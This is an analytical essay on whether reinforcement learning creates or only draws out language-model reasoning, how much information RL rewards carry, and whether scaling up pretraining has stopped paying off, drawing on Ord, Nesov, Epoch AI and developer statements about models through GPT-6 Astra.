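Tang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model, in one of the largest public tests of this approach. The model learned from fewer attempts than one with 104 billion parameters and reached a higher level. They describe a first phase of "discovery", which widened the range of problems the model could solve, and a longer phase of "sharpening". But they say this first phase unlocked dormant pathways, which sounds closer to drawing out an ability than creating one.

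Base models from 2026 show the same gap between occasional and reliable success. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that recent base models from Alibaba and NVIDIA can solve difficult problems without examples in the prompt, but may do so infrequently.

Better pretraining seems to make later training more effective. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that pretraining loss predicts a model's score after a lot of reinforcement learning more closely than it predicts the score just before. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the gains from more reinforcement learning with an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off. The first paper finds that the level of this plateau also follows pretraining loss in networks of 20 million parameters. The direction of these results is useful, but networks that small are a poor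 guide to where the plateau lies for a leading model.

### How much information the reward carries

Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for the computing it uses. In pretraining, the model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, the amount needed to pick one token from the vocabulary. This falls to about 3 bits later in pretraining, when the model can already guess most of the text. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most 1 bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than the 3 bits late in pretraining. For a task that takes a million tokens, it is 3 million times less.

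An attempt provides a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, it provides 0.08 bits on average, so the hard problems that seem most useful for extending a model's range provide little information.

Reinforcement learning can provide very little information in total. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem. That makes 1.6 million attempts, which provide at most 1.6 million bits. Pretraining, at 3 bits per token, would get that much from about four novels. The Qwen 3 models were pretrained on 36 trillion tokens. So little information seems unlikely to teach a model many new skills, but it could easily be enough to change which existing skills the model uses.

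Ord gives several reasons to treat his figures with caution. They are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. A reward for partial success could carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a proof worked is much more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

The difference in value could remove most of the gap. In the earlier example, one token in 10,000 depended on a deduction, and learning it reduced the loss on that token by 3 nats, or 4.3 bits. Pretraining then provides 4.3 bits about deduction per 10,000 tokens, while reinforcement learning with attempts of that length provides at most 1, so the ratio falls from 30,000 to about 4. With million-token attempts, the ratio would still be over 400. This is only an illustration, because the frequency of such tokens was invented for the example.

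Reinforcement learning can also teach a deep skill from few bits of information. DeepMind's Go programs became far better than any person by learning from games they played against themselves. Ord accepts this but suspects that the real drawback is a lack of breadth, because a system that was superhuman at Go couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, whereas reinforcement learning mostly improves the subjects they choose.

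The evidence is mixed on whether training a model on one subject improves its performance on others. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

### What this means for pretraining alone

If reinforcement learning only draws out existing ability, a base model allowed to write out its steps already reasons better than its first answers suggest. Better sampling can recover some of that ability, and an automatic checker can recover more. But the base model's ability would also limit every product built on it. Nesov notes that base models are still unreliable on many important tasks, even with 400 attempts, so such a limit would be crippling.

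If reinforcement learning creates ability, no sampling method can make up for what the base model lacks. Reinforcement learning could then keep improving the model after good text ran out, as long as developers had suitable problems and a way to check the answers.

The experiments support a position between these two. Short reinforcement learning runs on familiar problems mostly make existing solutions more reliable. Training on problems just beyond the model's range can produce longer chains of reasoning than before, provided that pretraining taught the individual steps and the model sometimes succeeds. A base model that writes out its steps can therefore sometimes reason deeply, but not reliably enough for a task with many stages. If the model will receive post-training, pretraining only needs to teach the steps and produce enough early successes for post-training to build the long chains.

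## Has scaling pretraining stopped paying off at the frontier?

Post-training needs a base model that already knows the individual steps, so it matters whether larger pretraining runs still produce better base models. Since late 2024, many people have said that they don't. They may mean any of three things:

1. The scaling law broke, so the loss no longer falls as the formula predicts.
2. Developers stopped increasing the compute they spend on pretraining.
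3. Each increase brought less practical benefit than the one before.

Any of these can be true without the others. The law can hold while the last hundredths of a nat make little difference to anyone's work, and a company can stop enlarging its models because it has run out of chips. Ord draws the same distinction and thinks that the law may well still hold but that the other two have changed.

### The reports of late 2024

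The Obsolete Newsletter collected the first reports in November 2024. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. *The Information* described Orion, a new OpenAI model that chief executive Sam Altman had expected to be much better than the last one. According to employees, Orion beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, and it might not be any better at programming. They and other researchers blamed a shortage of good text and said that synthetic text was making new models resemble old ones.

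These reports mostly support the third claim. None of them includes a measured loss that missed the predicted curve. The newsletter also points out that Safe Superintelligence had much less money than its rivals, so it suited Sutskever to say that size was becoming less important.

In December, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He reasoned that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. This forecast about the supply of text is compatible with a scaling law that holds until the text runs out.

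### GPT-4.5 and what the law predicted

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the closest public test of scaling pretraining alone, because OpenAI had not trained it to write long solutions before answering. OpenAI published figures comparing it with GPT-4o, its previous general model, and o3-mini, a small model trained heavily with reinforcement learning.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
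|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three tests, and much higher in mathematics. But o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on all three and cost far less to use. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API less than five months later. According to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Claude model.

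Nesov and others reply that people expected too much. Nesov estimates that pretraining took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 3 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, or 15 times as much. GPT-4 had taken more than 60 times as much as GPT-3.

Under the revised scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, has a removable error of 0.19 nats. Balanced models with the compute Nesov estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 would have 0.08 and 0.05. The error therefore falls by about 0.11 nats from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 0.03 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, less than a third as much. The real models weren't balanced dense networks trained on the same text, so the exact values mean little, but even if the law held, the second improvement would have been smaller. Outsiders can't check whether it held because OpenAI doesn't publish the loss.

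Ord accepts much of this but still thinks that a tenfold increase in compute brings less improvement than it used to. One possible reason is that developers had already used all the books they could get, which left them with material such as Reddit comments.

### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run

The second claim was true for a while, at least for OpenAI. Earlier GPT models had each taken roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to keep up that pace. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, released in August 2025, instead took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

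Chips were one reason. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. The run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to answer users and run experiments. You thinks that would have been "pretty irresponsible". Scaling up 100-fold every two years also requires ten times as much computing capacity each year, which he considers unrealistic.

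At first, reinforcement learning was also a much cheaper way to improve a model. Suppose a company spends $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning costs an extra $9 million, while ten times as much pretraining costs an extra $900 million. After two tenfold increases, reinforcement learning also costs $100 million, and the next one costs as much as it would for pretraining. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, made this argument when he wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" but was waiting for reasoning to catch up.

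A large model is also expensive to run after training. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company used to focus on raw pretraining ability and now balances it against the cost of running the model, so it doesn't necessarily build the largest model it can. Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for a smaller model, because the model has to write millions of long attempts during training.

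Some outside analysts think memory limited model size. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters needs 2 terabytes, but an older eight-chip Nvidia server holds only 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes. Newer systems that link 72 chips hold 14 to 20 terabytes. On this account, OpenAI had to keep its main model small until it had enough of the newer systems, while Google could use its own chips. A critic of the argument notes that DeepSeek served its 671-billion-parameter V3 from groups of 320 chips spread over 40 servers, so developers can work around the limit, though perhaps less efficiently.

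### Two routes to a better model

The year after GPT-4.5 allows a rough comparison between companies. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (of the research firm SemiAnalysis) (2026) claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress at OpenAI came from post-training and longer answers, without a new pretraining run.

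Google seems to have relied more on pretraining. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training. He said the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen and that there were "no walls in sight". Kourabi and Patel estimate that post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5% as much compute as its pretraining. They think the share rose for Gemini 3 but stayed low compared with that of other companies.

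Both routes evidently worked. But neither account includes a compute figure, and Vinyals spoke of improving pretraining, which covers better data and better network designs as well as size. If Google's researchers found a way for a model to learn more from the same number of operations, that is good news for pretraining but little evidence of what happens when a company only adds chips.

Size alone wasn't enough for a third company, xAI. Transformer reports that it pretrained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, yet observers didn't find the model markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Estimates of its training compute range from around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so the amount of scaling is uncertain by a factor of ten.

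Kourabi and Patel also say that OpenAI had "pretraining problems", which it has since fixed. Those problems may be another reason for the gap after GPT-4.5. Very large runs are difficult to engineer, so one company's failed or disappointing runs aren't necessarily evidence of a general limit.

### What developers disclose about the models of 2026

OpenAI went back to large pretraining runs in 2026. In the interview with Kantrowitz, before GPT-5.5 was released, Brockman called the model, codenamed "Spud", "a new base" and "a new pre-train", and said it drew on about two years of research. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* cites no OpenAI document for the stronger claim in its title.

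Brockman also credited "better base models" with much of the improvement in OpenAI's programming models in December 2025, four months before GPT-5.5. That is hard to reconcile with Kourabi and Patel's claim that the whole GPT-5 series shared GPT-4o's base. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had trained an old base further instead of starting again, but the company hasn't said that it did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without specifying how much each contributed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was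 a new pretrain, and Brockman replied that OpenAI wasn't discussing internal details.

The number of chips isn't enough to work out the compute, because OpenAI hasn't said how long the run lasted or how much of it was pretraining. Brockman says a lot of the compute went into safety and alignment. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for this generation, then 100,000 of them do about 8.6 × 10²⁴ a day, so they would match Nesov's estimate for GPT-4.5 in 35 days and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 116.

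The table lists what developers have disclosed alongside what outsiders infer. The compute figures for the two open models follow from their published active parameter and training token counts.

| Model | Disclosed about pretraining | Outside inference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | A new base model | Larger than GPT-5.4, because each token costs twice as much |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No size or compute | Much larger than Claude Opus, because each token costs five times as much |
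| GPT-6 Astra | Part of OpenAI's largest training run | More total compute than GPT-4.5 |
| Gemini 4 | No size or compute | Too little to go on |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion active parameters, over 32 trillion tokens | About 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | About 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Nobody seems to have published a careful compute estimate for any of the closed models. Price is a poor guide to a model's size because it also depends on competition and on how many suitable chips the company has. GPT-5.5 costs more per token than GPT-5.4 but, according to The Next Web, generates text just as fast. It may be only slightly larger, or OpenAI may run it on better hardware.

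The open models provide firmer evidence. Both used less than half the pretraining compute that Nesov estimates for GPT-4, yet they are far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. Much of the progress since 2023 therefore didn't require larger pretraining runs. Some of it relied on other models' compute, because developers of open models train on text that stronger models wrote.

### Dividing up the gains

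Ord tried to measure one part of this division in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). *Inference* means running a finished model, so inference scaling means using more compute on each answer. He used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can generate more or less reasoning before it answers, and assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

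For each test, he plotted Claude 3.7's score against the number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line. The older model fell below this line, and the vertical gap is the improvement from reinforcement learning at the same answer length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
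|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the split was about even. They attributed all of the new model's gains with thinking switched off to training, although it still wrote about twice as much as the old model in that mode. Ord's method corrects for that extra length.

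The result covers three tests and one pair of models from one company. A straight line also can't continue to 100%, though Ord says a curve that levels off leads to the same conclusion. His shares don't measure what pretraining contributed, because he assumed both models had the same base.

They also don't show that reinforcement learning was unimportant. Longer answers helped because this training had taught the model to use up to 30 times as many tokens productively. When two changes depend on each other, each one's share of the improvement depends on which we count first. The same problem arises with pretraining, since Brockman says the stages of training multiply each other's effects.

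Suppose a better base model doubles the success rate on some task and better post-training triples it, so that together they raise it from 10% to 60%. If we count the base model first, it raises the rate from 10% to 20%, which is 10 of the 50 points gained, or 20%. If we count it last, it raises the rate from 30% to 60%, which is 30 of the 50 points, or 60%. Both answers are valid, so pretraining's share of the gain depends on the order in which we count.

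Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to Ord's economic conclusion that progress of this kind makes AI steadily more expensive to use. Suppose an old model spends $1 on a job that costs $100 when a person does it, and a new model spends $10 on a job that costs $1,000. The new model uses ten times as much compute, but it still costs 1% of what a person would. Redwood reserves the term inference scaling for gains that require spending a higher percentage of the human cost. This is a good objection to treating every long answer as a sign of rising relative cost, but it doesn't change Ord's three results. Both of his models answered the same questions, so the human cost stayed the same while the number of tokens rose.

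Some evidence suggests that the later step to GPT-5.5 was different. The Next Web reports OpenAI's claim that the model beat GPT-5.4 on a range of tests while using fewer tokens, so longer answers can't explain that gain. GPT-5.5's much higher score on nested arithmetic without written steps is further evidence of a difference. The new base model is an obvious possible cause, but OpenAI presumably changed the post-training too, and it hasn't published a comparison that keeps one of them fixed.

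How soon developers will need larger base models depends partly on how much further reinforcement learning can scale. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, that would raise the cost from $1 million to $10 billion. Ord expects most further gains from reasoning models to require ever longer answers. Nesov and others see the rapid growth of reinforcement learning between 2025 and 2027 as mostly a one-time boost, after which progress will depend on pretraining again.

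### Why a rising index doesn't settle it

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together, so it can compare models that were given different tests. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose about 10 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 (about 126) to GPT-5 in August 2025 (150), then about 16 points a year to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (167).

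The index shows that progress didn't stall, but it can't show whether OpenAI's return to pretraining caused the faster progress in the second period. It measures finished models, so a model gets the same score whether its ability comes from a bigger base model, better data, more reinforcement learning or ten times as many tokens per answer. All of these changed in both periods.

Separating the effects of pretraining, post-training and answer length would take an experiment that applies the old and the new post-training separately to both an old and a new base model, then tests the four resulting models at several answer lengths. A large developer could do this with models it already has, but outsiders can do it only with small open models.

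### A limit or a pause?

Sutskever still thinks that scale is no longer the most important factor. In a second interview with the podcaster Patel, in November 2025, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said research now matters more again. He granted that 100 times more scale would make a difference, but didn't believe it would transform everything. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people do.

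Yann LeCun thinks that predicting text can't lead to human-level intelligence, however large the model. He finds that the text used to train the largest models contains about as much data as a four-year-old has seen. In his view, a machine has to learn how the physical world works by predicting what happens in it. His objection doesn't depend on recent results, and further gains on written tests wouldn't answer it, because he doesn't claim that those scores will stop rising.

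A panel of experts convened from Stanford University writes the AI100 report every five years. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the November 2026 edition. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but says that good new data is running short and that compute for leading models costs too much. It expects further progress to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and letting models think for longer. These are practical reasons for developers to stop scaling, and they would apply even if the scaling law held exactly.

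Epoch AI's researchers and several developers, however, see a pause in scaling pretraining. Transformer reports that Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, reversing the drop with GPT-5. OpenAI's statement about its largest run is consistent with that, though it doesn't give pretraining's share of the compute. Brockman told Kantrowitz that better pretraining makes every later step easier, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes as it practises. He also said the debate about how far text models can go was over and that they would lead to artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's business depends on that claim being true, while Sutskever's and LeCun's companies depend on there being a better approach.

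Ord is in between. He thinks pretraining contributes roughly half as much to AI progress as it did before GPT-4, and that this slump may be permanent.

New hardware should soon make the two views easier to tell apart. In 2025, You expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. At the rate assumed above, that many chips could finish such a run in about a month. If developers still choose not to enlarge pretraining then, or if they enlarge it and gain little, a shortage of chips will no longer explain the result.
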